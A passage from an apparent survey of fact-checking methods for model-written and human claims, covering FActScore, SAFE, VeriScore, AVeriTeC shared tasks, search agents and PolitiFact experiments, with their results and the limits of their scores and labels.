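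The measurements give this explanation little support. Two language models with a ρ above 1 had blind spots above 60 percent, and two with a ρ below 1 had blind spots below 10 percent, but the second pair had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which could explain the difference by itself. The paper also gives 64.5 percent as the starting average for these four models, although their individual figures average about 36 percent. The training-data explanation has much better support.

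### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have a small and sometimes negative blind spot on Tsui's benchmark. When the error is in their own reply, several of them most often begin with "Wait". The table compares ordinary models with related reasoning models on errors in the model's own reply, averaged over the three datasets. Each of the two Qwen3 rows compares two modes of a single model.

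| Models | Ordinary | Ordinary, with "Wait" added | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 and phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Adding "Wait" to an ordinary model gives it most of the reasoning model's ability to recover from these errors, which supports the idea that training on corrections teaches models when to use knowledge they already have. Chen and colleagues counted explicit rejections and found a less uniform pattern. DeepSeek R1 rejected the planted error in all 57 trials, wherever it appeared. Qwen3 30B in reasoning mode rejected 53.3 percent of errors in its own reasoning and 83.3 percent when they were also in the memory.

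Recovering from a whole line of bad reasoning is harder. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had been trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. When asked, most could identify passages that were empty rambling or addressed an unrelated question. But when the researchers inserted such passages into the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell, and the models often continued with the unrelated question. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after incorrect reasoning helped considerably, but the models still did worse than when they solved the problem from scratch.

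The models were also much worse at recognising an incorrect line of reasoning than at solving the problem themselves. Yang and colleagues had told them not to solve the problem while judging, which removed an obvious way of checking. Still, the result shows that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one.

These gains come mostly from problems that a model can work out again, such as 5 × 16. Correcting a wrong date that the model has learned usually takes an outside source.

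## Checking model-written text against outside evidence

Evidence-based checking means looking a claim up instead of relying on what a model learned in training. Obeso and colleagues labelled the training data for their probes this way. Most current methods for checking long answers build on FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024).

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, collected biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT and ChatGPT, two OpenAI models, wrote from memory, while PerplexityAI searched the web first. The average biography contained 26 to 41 facts, depending on the system. About 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict per sentence would have been misleading. The researchers therefore scored each biography by its atomic claims:

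f(y) = (atomic claims in y that source C supports) / (all atomic claims in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Refusals don't count.

Later systems usually follow five steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. Retrieve documents that may bear on it.
4. Judge whether they support it.
5. Average the verdicts.

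The original FActScore has no separate rewriting step. An invented answer to the request "Tell me a bio of Ilse Marn" shows why that matters: "Ilse Marn was an engineer who designed the Varnholm lighthouse, which opened in 1887. Her sister was Greta Marn. She taught at the harbour school. Ilse also kept bees." The source used to check the answer is an encyclopedia.

| Atomic claim | What the encyclopedia contains | Supported? |
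|---|---|---|
| Ilse Marn was an engineer | The same | Yes |
| Ilse Marn designed the Varnholm lighthouse | The same | Yes |
| The lighthouse opened in 1887 | An opening date of 1878 | No |
| Greta Marn was Ilse's sister | The same | Yes |
| She taught at the harbour school | Greta taught there; nothing about Ilse teaching | Depends on who "she" is |
| Ilse Marn kept bees | Nothing about bees | No |

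The score is 4/6, or 0.67, if "she" means Greta, and 3/6, or 0.50, if it means Ilse. The claim about bees may be true, but it lowers the score as much as the wrong year does. If "she" means Greta, an encyclopedia that mentioned the bees would raise the score to 5/6, or 0.83, without any change to the answer.

The score therefore measures support from a chosen source, which isn't the same as truth. Min and colleagues also assume that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions. The researchers warn that the method may not suit human-written text that is nuanced or deliberately deceptive.

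People did the checking at first, which cost $4 per biography. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the claims, depending on which system had written it. The researchers then automated the work and tried ChatGPT as the judge, first relying on its memory alone and then giving it passages from Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of claims that people and ChatGPT accepted as supported.

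| Author of the biographies | People | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT judged biographies from memory, it overrated its own by 32 percentage points and InstructGPT's by 40. Giving it Wikipedia passages cut these gaps to 7 and 5 points. So for the two models that wrote from memory, having evidence mattered much more than whether ChatGPT was judging its own text.

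The best automatic version came within 2 points of the human score for each system, but this doesn't mean that 98 percent of its verdicts were right. The scores are averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A checker that guessed at random would accept 50 percent of InstructGPT's claims, only 7.5 points from the human figure.

### SAFE and the open web

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) added the rewriting step and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It resolves pronouns and vague references, drops claims irrelevant to the question, and by default runs five searches for each remaining claim before judging it.

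SAFE also addresses a weakness of FActScore, which favours short answers that state only facts unlikely to be wrong. It sets a target number of supported facts, K, and defines recall as the number of supported facts divided by K, capped at 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of claims that are supported. If K is 8 and the biography of Ilse Marn has four supported claims out of six, recall is 0.50, the supported share is 0.67 and F1@K is 0.57.

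Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared both systems with their own, BAFE, in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. Three people with full internet access labelled 786 atomic claims from biographies, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer.

| System | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
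| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore did worst mainly because its evidence was too narrow. For example, one biography of Lanny Flaherty included the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page confirms this but Flaherty's doesn't, so FActScore labeled the claim unsupported. SAFE used the most searches but didn't do best. Zhao and colleagues found that its searches often returned duplicates, and they think the extra snippets sometimes misled the judge.

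### True claims without support

Recent audits show that these systems reject many true claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) examined VeriScore, a later system that extracts only verifiable claims and compares each with ten search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. On the claims where the two agreed, 97 percent of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65 percent of its rejections were.

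This can distort the scores considerably. In biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, VeriScore accepted an average of 35 percent of the claims. If the audit's rates apply there, the evidence supports about 57 percent. The accepted share for the same biographies also fell by about 20 percentage points when Amatya and colleagues replaced the web search with the subject's Wikipedia article.

The problem is worse with harder material, such as research reports that AI agents compile from many sources. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on such reports in *DeepFact*. SAFE gave the right verdict on 55.9 percent of the claims and accepted only 41 percent of the supported ones. A claim in such a report may combine findings from several papers, in which case no single search snippet confirms it.

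The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, uses the whole report as context, retrieves documents and generates follow-up questions about each one. It was right 83.4 percent of the time and cost $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of up to ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3 percent. The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval because the researchers had used versions of it to propose corrections to the benchmark's labels.

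### Errors in the labels

Huang and colleagues wanted to correct experts' labels because they contained many mistakes. They had asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, with claims whose answers were known hidden among the rest. The specialists judged 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. About four in five of these claims contained planted errors, so the specialists must have missed at least about a quarter of those errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9 percent after they reviewed the verdicts and reasoning of three successive AI checkers.

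Established benchmarks also contain errors. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took 1,749 examples from 14 collections of claims paired with documents. They looked for cases where a model disagreed with the human label and three AI judges found the model's reasoning sound. People then inspected these 344 cases and found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous cases and only 68 clear mistakes by the model.

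At least 6.7 percent of the examples were therefore mislabelled and 9.1 percent were ambiguous. The true figures may be higher, because the method can't find errors that the models share with the annotators. In one ambiguous example, the text used both "Red Devils" and "United" for Manchester United, and a reader who didn't know the nickname could reasonably reach a different verdict. After the corrections, a small specialised checker called MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine models.

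Checkers can therefore look worse than they are. When Huang and colleagues re-examined cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels of Factcheck-Bench, a collection of claims from model answers, the checker's estimated accuracy rose from 82 to 93 percent. But re-examining only the disagreements can't lower the score, because cases where the label and the checker are both wrong still count as correct.

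Eleven of the 14 collections make up LLM-AggreFact, the standard benchmark for judging a claim against a supplied document. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best averages in November 2026 were about 79.5 percent, where guessing would score 50. Its own system, which combines three models, scored about the same as the best single model. Two of the three models, used alone, accepted about 89 percent of supported claims but rejected only about 67 percent of unsupported ones. Judging claims is therefore far from solved even when the model doesn't have to search for evidence, although label errors probably lower these scores.

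### The cost of looking things up

Writing a false claim is much cheaper than checking it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured the cost of checking misinformation articles written by language models. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it with an AI agent cost over 20 cents. Web searches made up about two thirds of that cost.

A checker can run fewer searches by using its own confidence. *EAVer* (2026) describes an agent that splits an answer into claims, rates its confidence in each and groups the claims by subject. It searches only if a group contains a claim it isn't highly confident in. The confidence ratings come from the model reading the text, so the same procedure could work on text by anyone. But a false claim that the agent is confident in can pass without a search.

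### What the prompt adds

Knowing where a text came from helps most with the rewriting step. Seo and colleagues had a model read each statement in their collections without its document and discarded the roughly 42 percent that were too unclear to verify. One was "This is not considered overpopulation." With the original question and answer, a checker can often work out what "this" refers to.

The request for a biography of Ilse Marn makes it more likely that "she" means Ilse, although the preceding sentence points to Greta. It also directs the search towards Ilse's encyclopedia entry. But once the claim reads "Ilse Marn taught at the harbour school", the request isn't evidence that she did. A checker has to look for the same evidence as it would if it had found the sentence on an anonymous web page.

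Even a careful rewrite can lose information. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Shortening this to "France has a population of 64.5 million" drops the date and the exclusion, but if everything stays in one claim, a wrong date makes the whole claim false. TriQua keeps the main statement together with its conditions but scores each part separately. On ChatGPT's biographies, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, slightly less than VeriScore's 9.0 when both used the same large model.

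Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured the effects of context and evidence separately. They took 1,913 claims from model answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. A model had already rewritten the claims so that each made sense on its own. The checkers had to label each claim supported, refuted or undecided. The table shows macro-F1, which averages F1 over the three labels. Random answers would score about 0.31.

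| What the checker received with the claim and date | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | LLM-jp-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.557 | 0.593 | 0.474 |
| The question and full answer | 0.544 | 0.586 | 0.307 |
| Extracts from up to ten web pages | 0.705 | 0.707 | 0.618 |
| Those extracts, the question and the full answer | 0.690 | 0.691 | 0.389 |
| The deciding passage | 0.776 | 0.761 | 0.741 |
| The deciding passage, the question and the full answer | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.370 |

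Evidence helped all three models, but the question and full answer helped none of them. LLM-jp-4, a small open model, began to treat the surrounding answer as proof. It called 54 percent of claims supported when given the deciding passage, and 93 percent when also given the question and answer. The other three small models in the study showed a similar bias. Showing a checker where a claim came from can therefore be harmful if the checker treats that context as proof.

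The test probably understates the value of context, because the rewriting step had already used it. The question and answer might well have helped with claims that still contained an unclear "it" or "this". The date could also matter, since the answers to 46 percent of the questions can change over time. But adding the date changed the scores by at most 0.063 and didn't always improve them.

The human annotators had candidate pages for all but two claims, but in 29 percent of cases they couldn't decide whether the claim was true. Checking each claim took three people and cost about $7.50 in total.

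### News stories by two models

News is harder to check than biographies because a recent or local event may have little coverage. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 write 92 news stories. The researchers extracted 1,337 claims by hand, rewrote them to make sense on their own and looked up the correct verdicts. Each model then checked claims from its own stories and the other model's.

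The table gives the results without web search, at temperature 0. It counts a correct verdict even if the model gave a faulty reason for it.

| Checker | Author of the stories | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 50.1% | 4.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4o | GLM-4 | 63.4% | 1.4% | 35.2% |
| GLM-4 | GPT-4o | 40.9% | 1.7% | 57.4% |
| GLM-4 | GLM-4 | 53.0% | 2.3% | 44.7% |

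GPT-4o and GLM-4 both did better at checking GLM-4's claims than GPT-4o's, by 13 and 12 percentage points respectively. GPT-4o was the better checker of both sets. Averaging the two models' differences between their own claims and the other's removes the effects of claim difficulty and checker skill, and leaves a disadvantage of less than one point for a model checking its own claims.

Both models gave more wrong verdicts on their own claims than on each other's, by an average of two points. They also accepted more of their own stories as accurate, although every story contained errors. GPT-4o accepted nine of its own 47 stories and two of GLM-4's 45, while GLM-4 accepted ten of its own and eight of GPT-4o's. The models could be somewhat lenient towards their own text, but the numbers are small.

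Most of these errors, however, came from false details that the researchers had put into the prompts. For instance, they asked for a report on a tennis final "held at Rod Laver Arena on January 20" when the match took place on January 27. The study therefore provides little evidence about mistakes that a model makes on its own, which may be harder for it to catch, as Cohen and colleagues found with ChatGPT.

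Whether a check failed depended much more on the story's subject than on its author. Yao and colleagues counted a check as failed if the verdict was wrong or missing, or if a right verdict had a faulty reason. Across the four pairings in the table, 31 to 51 percent of checks failed for national and international news, compared with 74 to 86 percent for local news. Failures were also less common for lasting facts, such as "Aryna Sabalenka is Belarusian", than for events. The researchers suggest that widely reported and stable facts appear more often in training data.

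When GPT-4o checked its own stories, it gave the right verdict on 87 percent of true claims but only 39 percent of false ones. It seldom accepted a false claim as true, but it gave no verdict on 56 percent of the false claims. Withholding a verdict is understandable, since a lack of information about a local event doesn't show that it didn't happen.

The researchers then searched Google for each claim from GPT-4o's stories and gave GPT-4o the top results.

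| GPT-4o on its own claims | True claims, no search | True claims, with search | False claims, no search | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 87% | 68% | 39% | 72% |
| Wrong verdict | 2% | 15% | 5% | 13% |
| No verdict | 11% | 18% | 56% | 16% |

Search raised the overall share of right verdicts from 50 to 71 percent, but also raised the share of wrong ones from 5 to 13 percent. Results improved only on false claims and got worse on true ones. Of the 92 wrong verdicts with search, the researchers traced 55 to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing.

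For 114 claims, the search returned no results. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and was right on 64. Yao and colleagues suspect that the lack of results prompted GPT-4o to guess that the claim was false. Such a guess would usually be right, since 76 percent of the claims from GPT-4o's stories were false. A checker that called every claim false would have been right more often than GPT-4o with search.

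In ordinary text, where most claims are true, the same behaviour could do more harm than good. If 90 percent of claims were true and the rates in the table stayed the same, search would lower the share of correct verdicts from about 82 to 68 percent. These rates come from one 2024 model that saw at most five short results per claim. In the Japanese study, newer models did better with web extracts than without them, but the researchers had chosen trustworthy websites in advance and made sure the extracts included the deciding passage.

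## Fact-checking claims that people made

When a politician or a website makes a claim, the checker can't query a model that produced it. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a widely used benchmark for checking such claims, contains 4,568 claims taken from journalists' fact-checks at 50 fact-checking organisations.

### From a journalist's article to a test claim

Annotators prepare each claim in stages, with a different person at each stage.

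1. The first person reads a fact-checking article, copies out the main claim and adds any context it needs. "We have 21 million unemployed", for example, needs a country. This person also records who made the claim, when and where.
2. The second person breaks the journalist's reasoning into questions, answers them from web pages and chooses a verdict. The pages must be older than the claim, and the fact-checking article itself doesn't count as evidence.
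3. The third person sees only the claim, the questions and the answers, and chooses a verdict independently.

If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat the second and third stages. If the new verdicts differ as well, the claim is dropped.

AVeriTeC gives each claim one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The last covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are literally true but leave out important context. In the original test set, 62 percent of the claims are refuted, 25.5 percent are supported, and about 6 percent fall under each of the other two verdicts. Journalists tend to check claims they suspect are false, so AVeriTeC probably has a far larger share of false claims than ordinary text.

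### One claim through the pipeline

The AVeriTeC team organises competitions, called shared tasks, in which research groups test their systems on the same hidden claims. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the format with a claim by US congressman Morgan Griffith, dated 2 November 2020: "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years." The annotators wrote three questions about the claim.

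| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What were total US greenhouse gas emissions in 2007? | 7,371 million metric tons |
| When did emissions drop? | In 2017, they were 6,472.3 million metric tons |
| Did emissions rise after 2017? | Yes, by an estimated 3.4 percent in 2018, after three years of decline |

Their verdict was conflicting evidence or cherry-picking.

A system receives the claim, the speaker and the date. It has to find evidence, usually by writing its own questions, and then choose one of the four verdicts. Most systems in the competition searched a "knowledge store" that the organisers compiled for each claim. Each store contained 955 documents on average, including the annotators' sources and many irrelevant pages.

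A system gets credit for a verdict only if its evidence is similar enough to the annotators' evidence. In 2023 and 2024, software measured this with METEOR, a score for overlap in wording. It matched each of the annotators' question-and-answer pairs with a different pair from the system, choosing the matches that gave the highest total:

evidence score = total METEOR score of the matches / number of annotators' pairs

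A verdict counted only if the evidence score was at least 0.25. Suppose a system's matches for the three greenhouse questions score 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. The average is 0.27, so the verdict counts. If the system finds nothing to match the third question, the average is 0.23, and even a correct verdict gets no credit.

Such a system would probably get the verdict wrong too. Emissions fell by about 12 percent between 2007 and 2017, so without the third answer the claim looks true. AVeriTeC would count "supported" as an error, though that verdict is defensible even with the third answer, because a 3.4 percent rise would leave emissions about 9 percent below their 2007 level.

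### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The first baseline used BLOOM, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to write questions for a Google search, and a smaller model to choose the verdict. It scored 15 percent. When the researchers gave the smaller model the annotators' evidence instead, it chose the right verdict for 49 percent of the claims, so finding evidence was the larger problem. ChatGPT, which couldn't search the web, scored 10 percent. It correctly accepted a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens, but cited a statement from the US Department of Agriculture that doesn't exist.

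InFact, which used GPT-4o, won the 2024 competition with a score of 63 percent. An updated baseline scored 11 percent. InFact did somewhat better on verdicts alone than on this combined score. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that 72.4 percent of InFact's verdicts were right on AVeriTeC's development set, where always answering "refuted" would be right 61 percent of the time.

The evidence score was a poor measure. People rated how well 278 samples of the systems' evidence covered the annotators' evidence, and their ratings barely correlated with the automatic score. Evidence that contradicted the annotators' figures could score highly because it used similar words. Even people often failed the test, and when a second group of annotators prepared 100 claims again, their evidence averaged only 0.22 against the original, below the threshold.

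For the 2025 competition, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, therefore introduced a different score. It checks the annotators' evidence against the system's in much the same way as FActScore checks a biography against Wikipedia:

recall = supported facts / all facts in the annotators' evidence

The verdict counts only if recall is above 0.5. This score correlated at about 0.40 with people's ratings of coverage, which is much better but far from perfect.

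The organisers also used 1,000 new claims from 2024 and required systems to use open models, run on one graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. The winning system, by the team CTU AIC, used Qwen3 14B and scored 33.2 percent, compared with 20.2 percent for the baseline.

The drop from 63 to 33 percent therefore doesn't show that systems got worse. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), which describes the winning system, reports results for five of the 2025 systems under both scoring methods. The winner would have scored 41 percent under the old method. Of the five, the system that did best under the old method scored 49 percent with it and only 20 percent with the new one.

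The next table breaks down each winner's scores by the correct verdict. The two columns can't be compared, but each shows which claims were hardest for that system.

| Correct verdict | 2024 winner | 2025 winner |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 64% | 18% |
| Refuted | 73% | 40% |
| Not enough evidence | 12% | 10% |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | 19% | 6% |

The 2025 winner did much better on refuted claims than on supported claims, and 72 percent of the 2025 claims were refuted. If 90 percent had been supported and the rest refuted, the same rates on each type of claim would give a score of about 20 percent. The published score may overstate how well the system would do on ordinary text.

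The 2026 competition can't be compared with either of these, because it used claims that combine text with images. According to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), the winner scored 54.6 percent.

### The same claims with easy and hard searches

A low score on AVeriTeC can mean that a system didn't find the evidence or that it misjudged what it found. To separate the two, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) checked the same claims using two collections of documents and a single model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

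The experiment used 100 claims from AVeriTeC, 100 from FEVER and 93 from FEVER 2.0. People wrote the FEVER claims for testing, using Wikipedia, and the FEVER 2.0 claims were meant to be difficult for automatic checkers. In the easy condition, the system searched a small store of only the evidence annotators had selected. In the hard condition, it searched 5.4 million Wikipedia pages for the FEVER claims, or the full collection of archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim, which averaged about 730 documents.

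The reported fall of 17 to 29 percentage points is for the study's reference system, which searches once, using both keywords and similarity of meaning, and gives the model up to eight passages to judge. Accuracy fell from 81 to 62 percent on FEVER, from 74 to 57 percent on FEVER 2.0 and from 65 to 36 percent on AVeriTeC. Across the six search methods that the researchers ran in both conditions, the drops ranged from 11 to 31 points.

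The next table shows how many of the reference system's verdicts were right for each kind of claim.

| Claims, by correct verdict | Number | Right with selected evidence | Right with full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted | 66 | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, not enough information | 34 | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted | 62 | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information | 31 | 25 | 8 |
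| AVeriTeC, supported | 21 | 17 | 14 |
| AVeriTeC, refuted | 66 | 42 | 20 |
| AVeriTeC, other verdicts | 13 | 6 | 2 |

On the Wikipedia claims, nearly all of the loss came from claims that should have received "not enough information". These were easy with the small stores, which held nothing on the subject for 39 of the 65 claims. The full Wikipedia has pages on those subjects, and when the model used it, it usually called the claims supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether any of these verdicts were justified.

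On AVeriTeC, most of the loss was on refuted claims, and the harder search is only one possible cause. The small stores contained the annotators' answers, which sometimes state the journalist's conclusion, while the full collections contained the raw text of web pages. The full collections also lacked at least one cited page for 60 of the 99 claims whose annotations cite a web page. Missing pages don't explain the whole loss, because the number of right verdicts also fell from 26 to 13 on the 39 claims with every cited page available. The system passed text from all the cited pages to the model for only six of those 39.

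### Do search agents recover the loss?

The researchers also let the model control the search. Their agent could choose search methods, read passages and search again, for up to twelve steps. The table shows accuracy with the full collections. The reference system appears twice because the researchers ran it twice with the same settings.

| System | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
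|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | About 1 |
| One search, second run | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% | About 1 |
| Search agent | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 8 to 11 |

On both FEVER sets, the agent did exactly as well as the second run of the simple system. Its lead on AVeriTeC was not statistically significant. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent was right 54.2 percent of the time and the simple system 55.7 percent. A more limited method, in which the model decides after each search whether it needs another, gained 1 to 4 points in one run. None of the methods recovered more than a small part of the loss.

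These results apply to a small model with fixed limits. A stronger model might plan its searches better, but Pavlíček and colleagues didn't test one as a search agent.

### Errors with the evidence in hand

Even with the small stores, the reference system got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. It answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and for 33 of these the model had received all the annotators' evidence.

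In 15 of the 33 cases, the model itself left the claim undecided. For instance, one film was described as science fiction, and the model didn't treat that as proof that the film isn't horror. In the other 18, the model chose supported, refuted or conflicting evidence, but the software's own checks replaced that verdict. One check, which looks for claims about what somebody said, mistook the noun "states" in a claim about Nigerian revenue for a verb. On AVeriTeC, these checks lowered accuracy from 71 to 65 percent.

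The researchers also had ten models judge the claims using the same passages. Each model answered "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims marked as supported or refuted, and larger models gave that answer no less often. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, because the researchers hadn't confirmed that the passages were sufficient to judge the claims.

### Political claims from memory and with help

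In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on claims checked by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. The main comparison used 6,137 claims. The models had to predict PolitiFact's rating, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they lacked information. The results are macro-F1 scores, not percentages of correct answers.

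Ordinary models answering from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. The reasoning models that improved gained 0.06 on average, and one did worse. The scores are low partly because a model gets no credit for a near miss, such as picking "False" when PolitiFact chose "Mostly false".

Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but the Gemini models did worse with it. Their answers almost never cited a web page, so the models may have made little use of the search tool.

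The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, software picked the three, six or nine most similar summaries from a database of about 24,000. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90 and DeepSeek V3's to 0.89. The average improvement across the models was 233 percent, which is large partly because the starting scores were so low.

However, each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and 98 percent of the time the top six summaries included the one for the claim being checked. The models could therefore score well by finding that summary and repeating its verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can reach the right rating when they have good information, but their experiment doesn't show this for claims that nobody has checked yet.

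The improvement from web search has the same problem. Without the summaries, the two GPT models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 44 to 46 percent of their answers.

### When the answer is already published

*The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) removed PolitiFact's pages from the search results before giving them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This stops the models from getting the verdict directly from PolitiFact, but other websites may have checked the same claim or reported PolitiFact's verdict.

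AVeriTeC's rule that evidence must be older than the claim doesn't completely prevent this either. Google sometimes misdates pages, and one organisation may check a claim before another does. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos estimate that about 6 percent of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites.

The 2024 competition had a larger leak. Because of an error in handling dates, the knowledge stores for some of the 1,215 newest claims included fact-checks of those claims. The winner scored 64 percent on the newest claims and 61 percent on the unaffected older ones, and the average system scored 30 and 27 percent. Part of this difference may be because the newer claims were easier, since a team that used Google instead of the stores also did better on them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues later released corrected stores.

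Published fact-checks can also be in a model's training data. Akhtar and colleagues point out that Qwen3, the most common model in the 2025 competition, was probably trained on data up to March 2025, while the test claims were from 2024. How much this helped is unclear. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, most of the PolitiFact articles were online before the models were trained, yet the models did poorly from memory.

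Existing fact-checks make well-known human claims easier to check than new ones, though a search should still find them when someone wants to know whether a rumour is true. In this respect, a politician's famous false claim can be easier to check than a model's own error, such as an invented opening date for the Varnholm lighthouse, which no journalist has looked into.

### Unknown authors and difficult searches

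Many of the failures on AVeriTeC, such as not knowing what to search for, would also happen with claims a model had written. For 20 claims, Akhtar and colleagues compared how often different search queries found complete evidence.

| Search query | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim itself | 6 of 20 |
| Questions written by a model | 9 of 20 |
| Questions written by the annotators | 16 of 20 |
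| All the queries used to build the knowledge store | 19 of 20 |

Some pages are also hard for software to read. One team in the 2024 competition found that, for 297 of 500 claims, text extraction had failed on at least one of the annotators' sources. The 2025 winner did worse on claims involving numbers, scoring 17 percent on them and 40 percent on claims about events. These problems don't depend on who made the claim.

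Other difficulties do depend on the author, but AVeriTeC measures only some of them. Its annotators use the journalist's article to add missing context before the test begins, but someone who finds a claim on an anonymous web page has no such article. The systems in the competitions also receive the speaker and date, and DeVerna and colleagues told their models who had made each claim. Scores on unedited anonymous text would probably be lower. The user's question often supplies the missing context for a model's own claim.

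People also sometimes want to mislead, which makes their claims harder to check. A cherry-picked claim may contain no false statement, so the checker has to work out what was left out. Some claims are hard to refute without knowing the argument behind them. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos mention the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks, which makes sense only to someone who knows the argument that making the vaccines requires a chemical extracted from sharks.

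The origin of a claim can also be evidence against it. In four of the AVeriTeC cases that Pavlíček and colleagues examined, the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators considered this enough to refute the claim, but the model's response was that the evidence didn't address the event itself. A model's answer can also mislead, for example by repeating a satirical article it found online, but the checker can at least compare the answer with the question and any sources the model used.

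Journalists often check claims about recent events, which may be missing from a model's training data. A model has the same problem when a user asks about last week's news, but its developer knows when the user asked and when the training data ends, and can make the model search. If a sentence is undated, it may be unclear whether the checker's training data is too old to judge it. DeVerna and colleagues didn't test breaking news separately, and most of their claims were old by the time of the experiment.

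Finally, people disagree about verdicts. When new annotators researched and judged 100 AVeriTeC claims again, their agreement with the original verdicts was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four possible verdicts, that means they agreed on about 71 percent of the claims. Some of the disagreement comes from finding different evidence, and some from claims like the one about greenhouse gases, where the verdict is debatable even though the facts are clear. A model's answer about emissions could be just as debatable, but a question like when a lighthouse opened usually has a single right answer. Benchmarks of model-written claims contain many such questions, whereas journalists often choose claims that people already dispute.

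## The same detectors on human and machine claims, without evidence

A checker that has no documents, or no time to search for them, can still judge a politician's claim using the knowledge stored in a language model. It can even use signals that researchers developed for checking a model's own answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues call this fact-checking without retrieval. They tested 18 methods with three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini) on nine sets of claims, some written by people and some by known language models.

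### What is left without the prompt

Each method gets only a single sentence, which rules out resampling. Many attention-based methods also lose most of their input, because they measure how strongly a model draws on the question and earlier text as it writes. Vazhentsev and colleagues still ran two trained detectors of this kind on Llama, which averaged AUROCs of only 0.66 and 0.63 across the nine sets.

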